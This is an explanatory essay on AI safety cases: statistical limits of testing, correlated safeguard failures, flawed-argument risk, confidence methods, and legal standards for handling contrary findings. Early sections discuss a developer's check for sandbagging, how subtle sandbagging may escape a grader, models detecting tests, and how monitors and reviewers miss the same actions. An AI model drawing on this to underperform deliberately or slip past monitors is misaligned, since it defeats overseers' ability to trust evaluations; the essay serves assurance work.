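Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests. It drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities, covering two partly trained versions, the final version, and a version trained only to be helpful. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort, and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. It also looked at tests on which later versions did much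 worse than earlier ones, and found innocent explanations.

By the rule of three, finding no sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts puts the rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided the grader would catch every case. If it would catch only one in ten, the upper bound is about 3%. Anthropic said that subtle sandbagging which the model never puts into words "could easily go undetected". Nobody knows what share of such cases the grader would catch, so the sample is very little evidence against skilled sandbagging, though it is good evidence against clumsy attempts.

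The commentary by thezvi suggests looking for inconsistent scores. Many abilities depend on the same knowledge, so a model that excels at ordinary biology but fails at a closely related dangerous task should be examined further. This would catch a model that underperforms only on dangerous tasks, but not one that also hides the related harmless abilities. However, such a model would be less useful to customers, and somebody would probably notice.

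### Test tasks and real tasks

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used. The same operating system might run well at one site and badly at another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

The scores from *EvalDetectBench* also give a rough measure of this problem for AI. If test tasks were just like real ones, no model could tell them apart, and every score would be close to 0.5. A score of 0.89 means a model can detect differences between the two. The figure probably overstates how artificial good tests are, because the test transcripts included many short questions and answers, while the real ones included more long coding sessions. A developer with access to its own customers' tasks could make a fairer comparison.

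A developer could build tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues tried this and replaced up to nine messages, but the original model's style still affected the judges' scores. These tests use realistic requests, though they may still contain clues that let a model recognize a test.

### Evidence from how the developer built the system

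Tests can't justify the developer's starting belief, so the justification must come from elsewhere, perhaps from its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose method has succeeded in all n of its past uses. With no other information, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The hypothetical developer could be 90% confident in its ninth model after eight safe ones, and 95% confident in its 19th after 18.

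Eight earlier successes could support the starting belief that the developer needs only if each one showed that the model met the same standard. Nobody has shown that eight earlier agents each caused fewer than one severe incident per hundred trillion tasks. The ninth model would also have to resemble the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. Similarity is even harder to judge when each new model has abilities that the last one lacked.

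Evidence about design is more useful when it concerns something simple. Zhao and colleagues note that manufacturers give self-driving cars separate safety systems that might only bring the car to a safe stop. Such a system may not need machine learning, so engineers could check it with conventional methods. The hypothetical developer can similarly put a small program between its agent and a hospital's database that rejects every delete command. An engineer can read that program, prove properties of it and test every command it accepts. The safety argument then depends on the agent's goals or knowledge only if the agent can get around the program.

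Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a description of the system, and the real system may differ. For example, an administrator at one hospital might give the agent a second login that bypasses the program.

### When failure rates can be multiplied

Developers often rely on several safeguards at once. If a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 1 in 100 dangerous actions, both will miss the same action 1 time in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. Four such safeguards, if all independent, would cut the risk by a factor of 100 million, enough to turn the 1 in 10,000 from the developer's tests into the one in a trillion it has claimed.

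That multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose 99% of dangerous actions are obvious and everyone catches them, while the other 1% are so subtle that nobody does. Each safeguard then misses 1 in 100, and so do all four together. The correct formula for two safeguards is:

P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the monitor missed)

Butler and Finelli showed how much a reliability estimate can depend on assuming that failures are independent. In their example, three versions of a program run side by side. Each fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

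In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

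AI safeguards have further reasons to fail together. The monitor may be a copy of the agent and share its blind spots, or the reviewer may read the monitor's summary before looking at the action. A human attacker may search for an input that gets past both the monitor and the reviewer. Before multiplying two safeguards' failure rates, a developer should show that the safeguards use different information and methods, and that no single fault or attacker can make both fail.

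The developer should then test the second safeguard on cases that got past the first. If the second misses 30 of 100 such cases, the combined miss rate is about 1 in 330, thirty times the rate obtained by multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates. This method works well for moderate rates. When the combined rate is very small, cases in which both safeguards fail are too rare for the developer to collect enough of them in practice.

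### People and experience

To assess misuse risk, a developer can test people as well as the model. In a human uplift study, researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well the groups do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) mentions a controlled trial in which Anthropic measured how much its model helped people plan and acquire a biological weapon. Such a study measures the help people get from the model more directly than quizzing the model on biology does.

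If 100 novices use the model and none completes a dangerous task, the success rate among such people could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, 10,000 people trying in earnest would produce 300 successes. Researchers can learn more by also measuring partial progress, but study volunteers may be less persistent than someone who wants to do harm.

Incident-free use avoids several of the problems with tests because the tasks, users and tools are real. If the agent completes its first 10 million tasks without a severe incident, the upper bound falls to 3 in 10 million per task. That still allows three severe incidents a year, and it would take 300,000 years of use at this volume without a severe incident to support the developer's claim. The record also counts only incidents that somebody noticed and traced to the agent.

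Experience is much better evidence about common harms than about rare catastrophes. If an agent performs 10 million tasks in its first year and deletes the wrong file once in every 10,000, it will make that mistake about 1,000 times, which is enough to measure the rate and see whether a fix works. A developer who waits for experience of a rare catastrophe will get most of its evidence from the event it was trying to prevent.

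Zhao and colleagues also calculated how far a good record carries over to a new version. Suppose the first version of a self-driving car has driven the 69 million miles that an assessor with strong prior confidence requires. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did, because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about the new version than about the old one. A developer who replaces its model every few months should therefore be careful about citing the previous model's record.

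### What to report about each test

A reader can't apply any of this to a report that says only "we tested the model extensively and found no severe incidents". McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard to address this problem, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though they say much of it also applies to areas such as cybersecurity. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups. The last column below applies them to the hypothetical agent.

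| Group | What the report should disclose | What a reader could then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat, the results that would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question with the model's answer | Whether a lost hospital record counts as a severe incident |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the developer set the grading criteria, who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the grading was | Whether 30,000 tasks came from 300 templates, and whether the grader would notice an incident |
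| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out its ability | Whether the agent had the same tools as in a hospital |
| Model performance | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether the developer reported an upper bound or only a zero |
| Baseline | How well people do and who they were, or another comparison and the reason for using it | How often a careful clerk makes the same mistake |
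| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the results, what would have disproved it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed before release, and notable disagreements | How many incidents would have stopped the release |

A safety case should specify which safeguards were active during testing, a detail that is easy to overlook. If a developer tests only the version that refuses dangerous requests, low scores may reflect the refusals, and the model may be far more dangerous once somebody finds a way around them. It is just as valuable for the developer to state what would have disproved the conclusion, especially if they wrote this down before seeing the results.

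Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. This lets the developer keep a dangerous test question secret without asking the public to take its word for the result.

STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can meet every criterion. Its summary checklist also has no separate question about evaluation awareness or sandbagging. A developer could use the software Li and colleagues released to measure how well its model, when asked, can tell the developer's own tests from real customer tasks, and add that score to its report. It could also hide sabotaged transcripts among the ones its grader checks and report how many the grader catches.

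## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Suppose the hypothetical developer has listed its hazards, reported its tests in full and calculated that the agent model's risk of a severe incident is 1 in 100,000 per year. That figure is right only if the argument behind it is sound. If the developer missed a hazard, or multiplied the failure rates of two safeguards that fail together, the true risk could be much higher.

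Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be a severe incident and let A mean that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The developer has calculated P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. A reader wants P(X), the overall risk, which also depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how dangerous the model would be in that case.

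Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. The safeguards might then not work, and the risk might return to 1 in 100 per year, the figure used earlier for an agent without safeguards. The formula gives:

P(X) = 10⁻⁵ × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

The total risk of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ is eleven times the developer's claim, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the developer did enough extra work to lower its own figure a hundredfold, the total would only fall to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. Looking for mistakes in the argument would reduce the total far more.

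The correction matters only when the claimed risk is small. Adding 1 in 10,000 to a risk of 1 in 10 makes no practical difference. A small risk can rise far more than it can fall, so although a mistake could also mean the developer overestimated the risk, a risk of 1 in 100,000 can fall by at most 1 in 100,000. The formula also covers claims of impossibility, such as DeepMind's claim that its model "could not cause severe harm". P(X | A) is then zero, and all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

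### How often careful arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model applies it to the case, and the calculation produces the number. Each can fail separately:

| Part | A past error | How the hypothetical developer might make a similar one |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating | It assumes that a model which fails a test lacks the ability |
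| Model | The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out the effect of lithium-7 and got 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 | It doesn't know about a second login at one hospital |
| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric | It enters a limit per task as a limit per year |

Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every paper got the scrutiny that the top journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on getting them right.

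These figures come from other kinds of work, but they suggest that 1% is a low estimate of the chance that an AI developer's argument is flawed. Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in all three real safety cases they examined, though a fallacy doesn't always affect the conclusion.

### Two colliders

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists answered with the cosmic ray argument, which is that particles collide in space all the time, often at much higher energies than in any collider, and the Moon and stars are still there. An analysis that was a key part of RHIC's safety report put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

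The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the reported risk.

The safety argument for RHIC turned out to have a gap. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. Even if such disasters were common, anyone considering the question would be on a planet that had happened to survive so far, and would see much the same evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. If they are right, the collider was safe all along, but its owners had relied for five years on an argument that did not establish this.

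The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it might create black holes. Physicists had assumed that any black hole it made would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. But two physicists had suggested using colliders to test the theory of Hawking radiation, so critics asked whether a safety argument should depend on the theory.

Giddings and Mangano replied in 2008 with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. The first was that several different physical theories imply that the black holes would decay. The second was that stable black holes would have to lose their electric charge quickly for those made in a collider to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless, and current physics suggests that they could not. The third was that stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime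 to consume it, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues consider the three together much stronger than any one alone. The same approach would help the hypothetical developer. Suppose it adds a second argument for its figure of 1 in 100,000, and this argument has a 10% chance of being wrong if the first is wrong. The chance that both fail is then 0.1%, and the total risk falls from eleven times the claim to about twice the claim:

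P(X) = 10⁻⁵ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

As with safeguards, this works only if the two don't share a weakness, such as an incomplete hazard list.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. That figure is useless as an estimate of the risk, because the chance that somebody made a mistake is far larger.

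Ord and colleagues did not think the LHC's safety report settled the question of risk. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, even a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires a probability of disaster below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the report's argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

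People who argue for counting this chance admit that we have very little idea what value to give the risk if the argument is wrong, and this is the weakest part of their case. A critic who chooses that value freely can make almost any activity look unacceptable. They reply that for something like dropping a pencil, no plausible mechanism leads to disaster, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. The value is easier to estimate for AI than for black holes, because the developer can look at what its agent does without safeguards, and people have described in detail how a model might help an attacker or sabotage a company. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are "very far from tiny", so anyone who takes them seriously is not worrying about a remote possibility.

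### No credible doubts

Assurance 2.0, the method that outside reviewers applied to DeepMind's safety case, sets a strict standard for judging whether an argument is sound. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires confidence that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision" to deploy the system. Doubts that could not change the decision may remain. For example, an engineer may be unsure whether the hoist's cable held 750 kg or 760 kg, because the hoist is safe to use either way. But if nobody knows whether the warehouse stores salt, the decision has to wait, since the answer could change it.

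Assessors check whether the evidence and logic support the conclusion, then look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and record how they resolved each one. Nobody can resolve every doubt. For those that remain, assessors estimate the probability and consequences, and somebody has to deliberately accept the risk and record that decision in the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, grade remaining doubts by risk. Significant doubts must be removed or reduced. Minor doubts may stay but must be counted, because ten might be acceptable when a hundred are not. A doubt is negligible only if even many similar ones together would stay below the threshold for concern, which is stricter than the everyday meaning of the word. An AI developer with several dozen doubts it calls negligible would have to show that their combined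 risk is negligible.

Machine learning makes the standard harder to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a safety case can't create reasons for safety that were missing from the design. Engineers can sometimes discover such reasons afterwards, but this may not be feasible for AI, which lacks the structure that would supply them.

### Seven parts at 99.3%

Confidence in a claim is different from any probability the claim states. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a weather forecast as a comparison. A forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20 can say they are 95% confident in the forecast. A developer could make a bold claim with low confidence or a modest one with high confidence.

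Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a published template on cyber misuse. The claim was that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rested on three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five days, and the model is offline one day after that. The argument also needed four supporting assumptions, making seven parts in all.

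Multiplying invented confidences of between 60% and 90% in each of the seven parts of a safety case fragment gave about 17% confidence in the whole fragment. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. To reach 95% by multiplication, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues expected this to be extremely difficult, and the fragment was only a small piece of a much larger case.

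Even 95% confidence in the argument would be far too low for the hypothetical developer. Under the formula, a 5% chance that the argument is wrong gives a risk of about 1 in 2,000 per year, fifty times the claimed risk. To keep the total risk within twice the claimed level, the developer would need 99.9% confidence in the argument. If the argument had seven equally doubtful parts, it would need about 99.99% confidence in each. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same formula for estimating the effect of being wrong, and cite guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency on nuclear software.

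More careful estimates won't solve another problem in the example. The template relies on monitoring after release because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has imagined. If the monitoring might be too slow, someone has to assess the risk of missing an unimagined attack, which requires knowing roughly how bad it would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, but they do not develop the idea.

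### Implausible numbers

Before trusting a figure for confidence, a reader should ask how the author calculated it. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use, because both produce very low results for almost any large argument. A more thorough case may even score worse, since each extra claim adds some doubt. They now choose the formula according to how the sub-claims are related. The table shows what happens in their example, where someone is 90%, 85% and 80% confident in three sub-claims:

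| How the sub-claims are related | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their doubts overlap as little as possible | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each makes the next more likely | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the hazards | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they overlap completely | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion independently | 99.7% |

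A developer who wants a high figure has a reason to prefer the last row. For the claim about cyberattacks, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplication was correct, because the developer has to complete every step.

Graydon and Holloway, whose critique Bloomfield and Rushby describe, examined 12 proposed methods of calculating confidence. They changed the inputs in many of the inventors' own examples and got implausible results. In one example, the argument was that a system is safe because its makers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. An AI developer using that method could be almost certain that it had missed a hazard and still report high confidence that its system is safe.

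In another example, a conclusion rests on two sub-claims with 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger sub-claim into ten, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the evidence is the same. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since an author should split a claim at its natural divisions. We can reasonably expect that of an engineer working alone, but less so of a company that profits from a high score.

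More broadly, they reply that reviewers should check the logic before anyone calculates a score. An argument with an incomplete hazard list would fail that check and never be scored. This deals with most of Graydon and Holloway's examples, but it relies almost entirely on the logical check to catch flawed arguments.

The new method can also give odd results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that the tests and the analysis are adequately diverse and independent, the method multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gives 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the analysis agreed with the tests.

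Engineers have tried simpler scores too. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes one that gives the number of known defeaters the author has resolved, such as eight out of ten. This score is easy to understand, but a developer who looked for only two defeaters and resolved both would appear to have done better than one who resolved eight of ten.

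Expressing confidence in words also causes problems. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Numbers are probably most useful for comparing parts of the same argument. In the cyber example, Barrett and colleagues calculated that resolving a doubt about the monitoring would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving one about taking the model offline would raise it only to 20%. Neither total is reliable, but the comparison suggests which doubt to investigate first.

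### Is high assurance worth attempting?

Some AI safety researchers think that if progress is fast, companies are unlikely to reach high assurance for future systems that outperform top human experts at almost all intellectual work. A strong safety case for such a system would have to show that even the most capable states could not steal its weights, and no company is likely to have security that good within a few years. The safety case would also have to rule out scheming, but a developer might reasonably believe its model is 80% likely to be safe and have no way to find out whether it is.

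These researchers also expect competition to stop any company from waiting years until it can make a strong case. Some think a careful company should not wait, because less careful rivals would take the lead. They would prefer developers to estimate the risk candidly and collect evidence that could convince outsiders if the danger is real. A test designed only to complete a safety case is of little use if a bad result would not change anyone's decision. Another complaint is that safety cases come from industries where the main difficulty is complexity, while AI developers also face attackers and perhaps a model that works against them.

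Advocates of safety cases reply that a developer's inability to make a case is important information. People would not board an aircraft whose builder could not show that it was safe. If governments required a case from every developer, companies would have a reason to pay for the missing research, and careful companies would lose less by waiting. A regulator could also start with a lower standard than the one for aircraft.

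The advocates' reply depends on governments acting in time, which the sceptics doubt. But the dispute is mostly about whether safety cases will stop dangerous releases. Developers don't have to call their risks negligible, but one that does needs high assurance to justify the claim. A developer that can't provide it can still publish the incomplete case with its best estimate of the risk, which is close to what the sceptics want.

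### Stating the weakest points

A developer that claims negligible risk should identify, in the safety case's summary, the step most likely to be wrong, give at least an upper bound on the chance that it is wrong, and estimate the risk if it is. The developer should say which of its supposedly separate arguments depend on that step. It should also list the doubts it left open, with the name of the person who accepted each one and the reason.

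The developer should then say what evidence would reveal a mistake in the argument. Ord and colleagues suggest using the argument to predict smaller, more common accidents and comparing the predictions with experience. If the developer's analysis of the agent implies about 20 wrongly deleted files a month and hospitals report 200, part of the analysis is wrong, even if no severe incident has happened.

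The weakest step in the hypothetical developer's argument is probably the assumption that only ten tasks a year are dangerous. The developer might write: "We think there is up to a 1 in 50 chance that this assumption is wrong. If it is, the risk of a severe incident could be as high as 1 in 100 per year." The formula gives a total of about 1 in 5,000 per year (0.02 × 0.01, plus the original 10⁻⁵). If such an incident could kill 50 people, this risk would be around the limit of what HSE considers tolerable at a major industrial site. The developer would then have to stop calling the risk negligible or find a second argument that doesn't depend on the same assumption.

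## Dealing with contrary findings

The hypothetical developer has told readers what evidence would reveal a mistake in its argument, and some of that evidence may turn up before release. For example, an outside team might catch the agent doing something it had no permission to do, or an engineer might refuse to sign the safety case. To answer such a finding, the developer has to show that it is wrong, change the system or the claim to fit it, or state how much risk it adds and who accepts that risk. Mentioning the finding in one sentence doesn't answer it, though many readers would think it did.

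Courts have had to decide how much of this to demand from public bodies, and they have not all demanded the same.

### A dismissed employee

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Universal Camera Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1951), the Board, a federal agency, had found that the company dismissed a man for giving testimony under a labour law, and had ordered it to take him back. The evidence conflicted, and the examiner who heard the witnesses had recommended dropping the case, but the Board overruled the examiner.

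Courts had to accept the Board's findings if "substantial evidence" supported them. Some judges had come to think they could consider only the evidence that supported the Board and ignore the rest. One appeals court admitted it had tried to overlook the "shocking injustices" that resulted. Congress then told courts to consider the whole record. Justice Frankfurter explained that a court judging whether evidence is substantial must take into account "whatever in the record fairly detracts from its weight".

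The examiner's report was part of that record. The Board could overrule the examiner without showing that he was clearly wrong, but its evidence might count as less substantial if an impartial, experienced examiner who had watched the witnesses reached the opposite conclusion. The appeals court had thought it practically impossible to give the report some weight without making it binding. Frankfurter disagreed and sent the case back, and the appeals court then refused to enforce the Board's order.

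At an AI company, the examiner's counterpart is the researcher who ran the tests and read the transcripts. A manager who overrules her may be right, but the safety case should still include her dissent. Her dissent should carry the most weight when it concerns something she saw that the manager did not.

This is a modest standard. Frankfurter did not let courts replace the Board's choice between "two fairly conflicting views", and he conceded that reading the whole record gives a judge no formula for weighing it. A developer could meet the standard by describing the evidence on both sides fairly and explaining why its own side is stronger.

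### An antibiotic and a potato

For 30 years, European farmers fed the antibiotic virginiamycin to pigs and poultry to make them grow faster. Scientists worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. Denmark banned the drug in 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition studied the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin throughout the EU anyway. According to *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the case law, Pfizer was the only company in the world that made the drug. Pfizer asked the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, to annul the ban, with the support of two Spanish farmers' associations.

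In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court held that the Council could depart from the scientific committee's opinion because scientific advisers have no democratic mandate to decide which risks the public should bear. But an institution that departs from such an opinion must give specific reasons, at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. The Council had drawn on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports from other expert bodies. The court found this sufficient and rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

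Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, argues that the judges checked whether the Council's conclusions followed from its premises, without deciding whether the premises were true. He also explains how a committee and a regulator can reach different conclusions from the same evidence and both be right. A careful scientist presumes that an effect does not exist until the evidence shows it, and tends to leave possibilities out of her conclusions. The regulator has to decide what to do before the evidence is settled. A finding of no evidence of danger may therefore be good science but a poor reason to release a model.

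The Council overrode reassuring advice out of caution, while an AI developer will more often want to override a warning so that it can release a model. The Pfizer rule suits the developer's situation at least as well, because a mistaken release may kill people, whereas a mistaken ban means that farmers' pigs grow somewhat less. For example, if a biologist has spent three months establishing that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, the developer can't dismiss her report with two paragraphs from the product team.

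Paskalev describes a different way of avoiding an answer. The European Food Safety Authority had supported a genetically modified potato on the premises that it was very unlikely to pass antibiotic resistance on to people and that the antibiotics concerned were unimportant in medicine. The World Health Organization then identified those antibiotics as very important. The authority kept its conclusion, now maintaining that either premise alone would have been enough. Five member states challenged the potato's authorisation, and the General Court annulled it in 2013 on procedural grounds.

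The authority's new position had some logic, because resistance that never reaches people can't harm them, whatever the drug. But the authority had stopped requiring both premises just when one of them failed. A developer whose sub-claim fails should redo the reasoning without it and show that the remaining premises can support the conclusion alone.

### Towers across the James River

Dominion, a power company, wanted to run a transmission line across the James River in Virginia, through the historic district around Jamestown, on 17 steel towers about 250 feet high. It needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps could skip a full environmental study only if it made a finding of no significant impact. The Corps made that finding, calling the effects on the historic sites "moderate at most".

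The Corps had received 50,000 comments, including 20 letters from the National Park Service. A specialist at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, called the Corps's analysis "scientifically unsound" and accused it of confusing the assessment of cultural sites with that of views. Other critics wanted photo simulations from more viewpoints. In response, the Corps consulted other agencies, visited the sites and twice made Dominion revise its simulations.

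In *National Parks Conservation Association v. Semonite* (2019), Judge Tatel of the D.C. Circuit held that the Corps's efforts were insufficient because the question was "not whether the Corps attempted to resolve the controversy, but whether it succeeded". The Corps had "obviously failed", since many of the criticisms, including the Argonne specialist's, came after Dominion's revisions.

The Corps also argued that the Interior Department had withdrawn the Park Service's objections. Interior Secretary Jewell had warned against the line, but her successor, Zinke, supported it. Tatel replied that the facts had not changed between their two letters, so the Corps still had to address them or explain why they no longer mattered. An AI company would face the same problem if a new head of safety dropped a predecessor's objection without new tests.

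Dominion had agreed to offset the harm, but most of the measures the Corps cited did nothing to make the towers less visible. They were reviews of whether the line was still needed or conservation work elsewhere in Virginia. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it responds to a finding about its agent by announcing a grant for safety research.

Tatel set two limits on the test, which taken literally might seem to let one stubborn expert block any project. The controversy must rest on concrete objections from people with relevant expertise, not just the anger of neighbours, and an agency need not follow other agencies' comments "slavishly". An unresolved controversy obliged the Corps to do the full study before deciding, but did not forbid the line.

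The standard therefore suits claims of negligible risk. A developer that hasn't answered an objection to its methods may still argue that the benefits of a release justify the risk, but it can't call the risk negligible. "Resolved" should mean that a competent outsider who reads the exchange can see how the developer met the objection, even if the critic never agrees.

The conservation groups that sued won an order cancelling the permit, but in May 2019 the court partly granted a request to reconsider it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (ELR) summary *National Parks Conservation Ass'n v. Semonite* (2019). That November, ELR also reports, a district court left the permit in force for a line that Dominion had already built. An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall weights it has published, so it should settle serious objections before release.

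### What survives of the Semonite test

The Corps lost partly because of a federal regulation that listed factors for judging whether an effect is significant. One was whether the effects were likely to be "highly controversial", and a single factor could be enough to require a full study. The Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the regulation, dropped that factor in 2020 and rescinded all its regulations in 2025. The same year, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on environmental studies. A court today might well uphold the Corps on the same record.

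Other parts of the judgment have a separate basis. Congress itself requires agencies to consult others with special expertise before completing a full study. The duty to give adequate reasons comes from general administrative law, so an agency still can't treat a new minister's letter as an answer to unchanged facts. The requirement that an agency make a "convincing case" for a finding of no significant impact comes from older D.C. Circuit decisions, and it is uncertain how strictly judges will apply it now.

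So expert controversy no longer triggers a full study under those regulations. The test is still valid as a standard for safety cases, because if qualified people have a specific, unanswered objection to how an effect was measured, nobody yet knows that the effect is small.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Unlike judges, who deal with contrary evidence that others present to them, engineers also have to look for it. Feakins and colleagues quote the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe. A contractor could take "compelling" to mean that it should act as the system's advocate.

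The ministry's safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, guards against this. In the guidance to Issue 4, the 2007 edition, the ministry tells contractors to try to refute the safety evidence and arguments throughout a system's life. Evidence that could undermine a previously accepted argument is called "counter-evidence", and contractors should document in the safety case how they search for, record, analyse and act on it. The ministry has since published newer editions.

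The method of defeaters is a procedure for following this advice. Someone writes down each doubt, called a defeater, and attaches it to the part of the safety case that it threatens. Until the doubt is resolved, everything that depends on that part stays unproven. The author can resolve it by rebutting it with evidence that it is false, by repairing the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or by accepting what is left as residual risk, with an estimate of its size and the name of the person who accepts it.

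The warehouse owner's hoist, which the owner claims can safely lift 500 kg, shows how this works:

| Defeater | What the owner finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody calibrated the scale used in the cable test | A calibrated scale gives 750 kg for the same weights | Rebutted |
| The warehouse stores salt, which weakens cables | Cables in salt stores lose up to 40% of their strength in a year, so this one might hold only 450 kg by the next inspection | Repaired: an engineer tests the cable every three months and replaces it if it fails |
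| Staff load 900 kg every December | Nothing stops them | Repaired: a cut-out stops the motor above 500 kg |
| The gate can trap a hand | A guard prevents serious injuries but not bruises | Accepted by the warehouse manager |

A rebuttal is also an argument, so it can have its own defeaters. If the second scale came from the same faulty batch as the first, the doubt about the cable test returns. A rebuttal also can't rely on evidence that the defeater casts doubt on. For example, if the doubt is about sandbagging, the rebuttal can't rely on test scores.

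The author should leave closed defeaters in the file. A reviewer who sees only the final argument can't tell whether anyone considered salt, and an engineer who later moves the hoist to another building needs to know why the cable is tested every three months. Critics can also use defeaters, as Barrett and colleagues did in their counter-cases against DeepMind's safety case, which are organised collections of them.

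### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod safety case shows how people can record contrary evidence without acting on it. In 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire shortly after refuelling in mid-air while supporting NATO troops in southern Afghanistan. The fire started in a bay that had no fire extinguishers and that the crew could not reach in flight. After warnings of fire and smoke, they sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft broke up within minutes.

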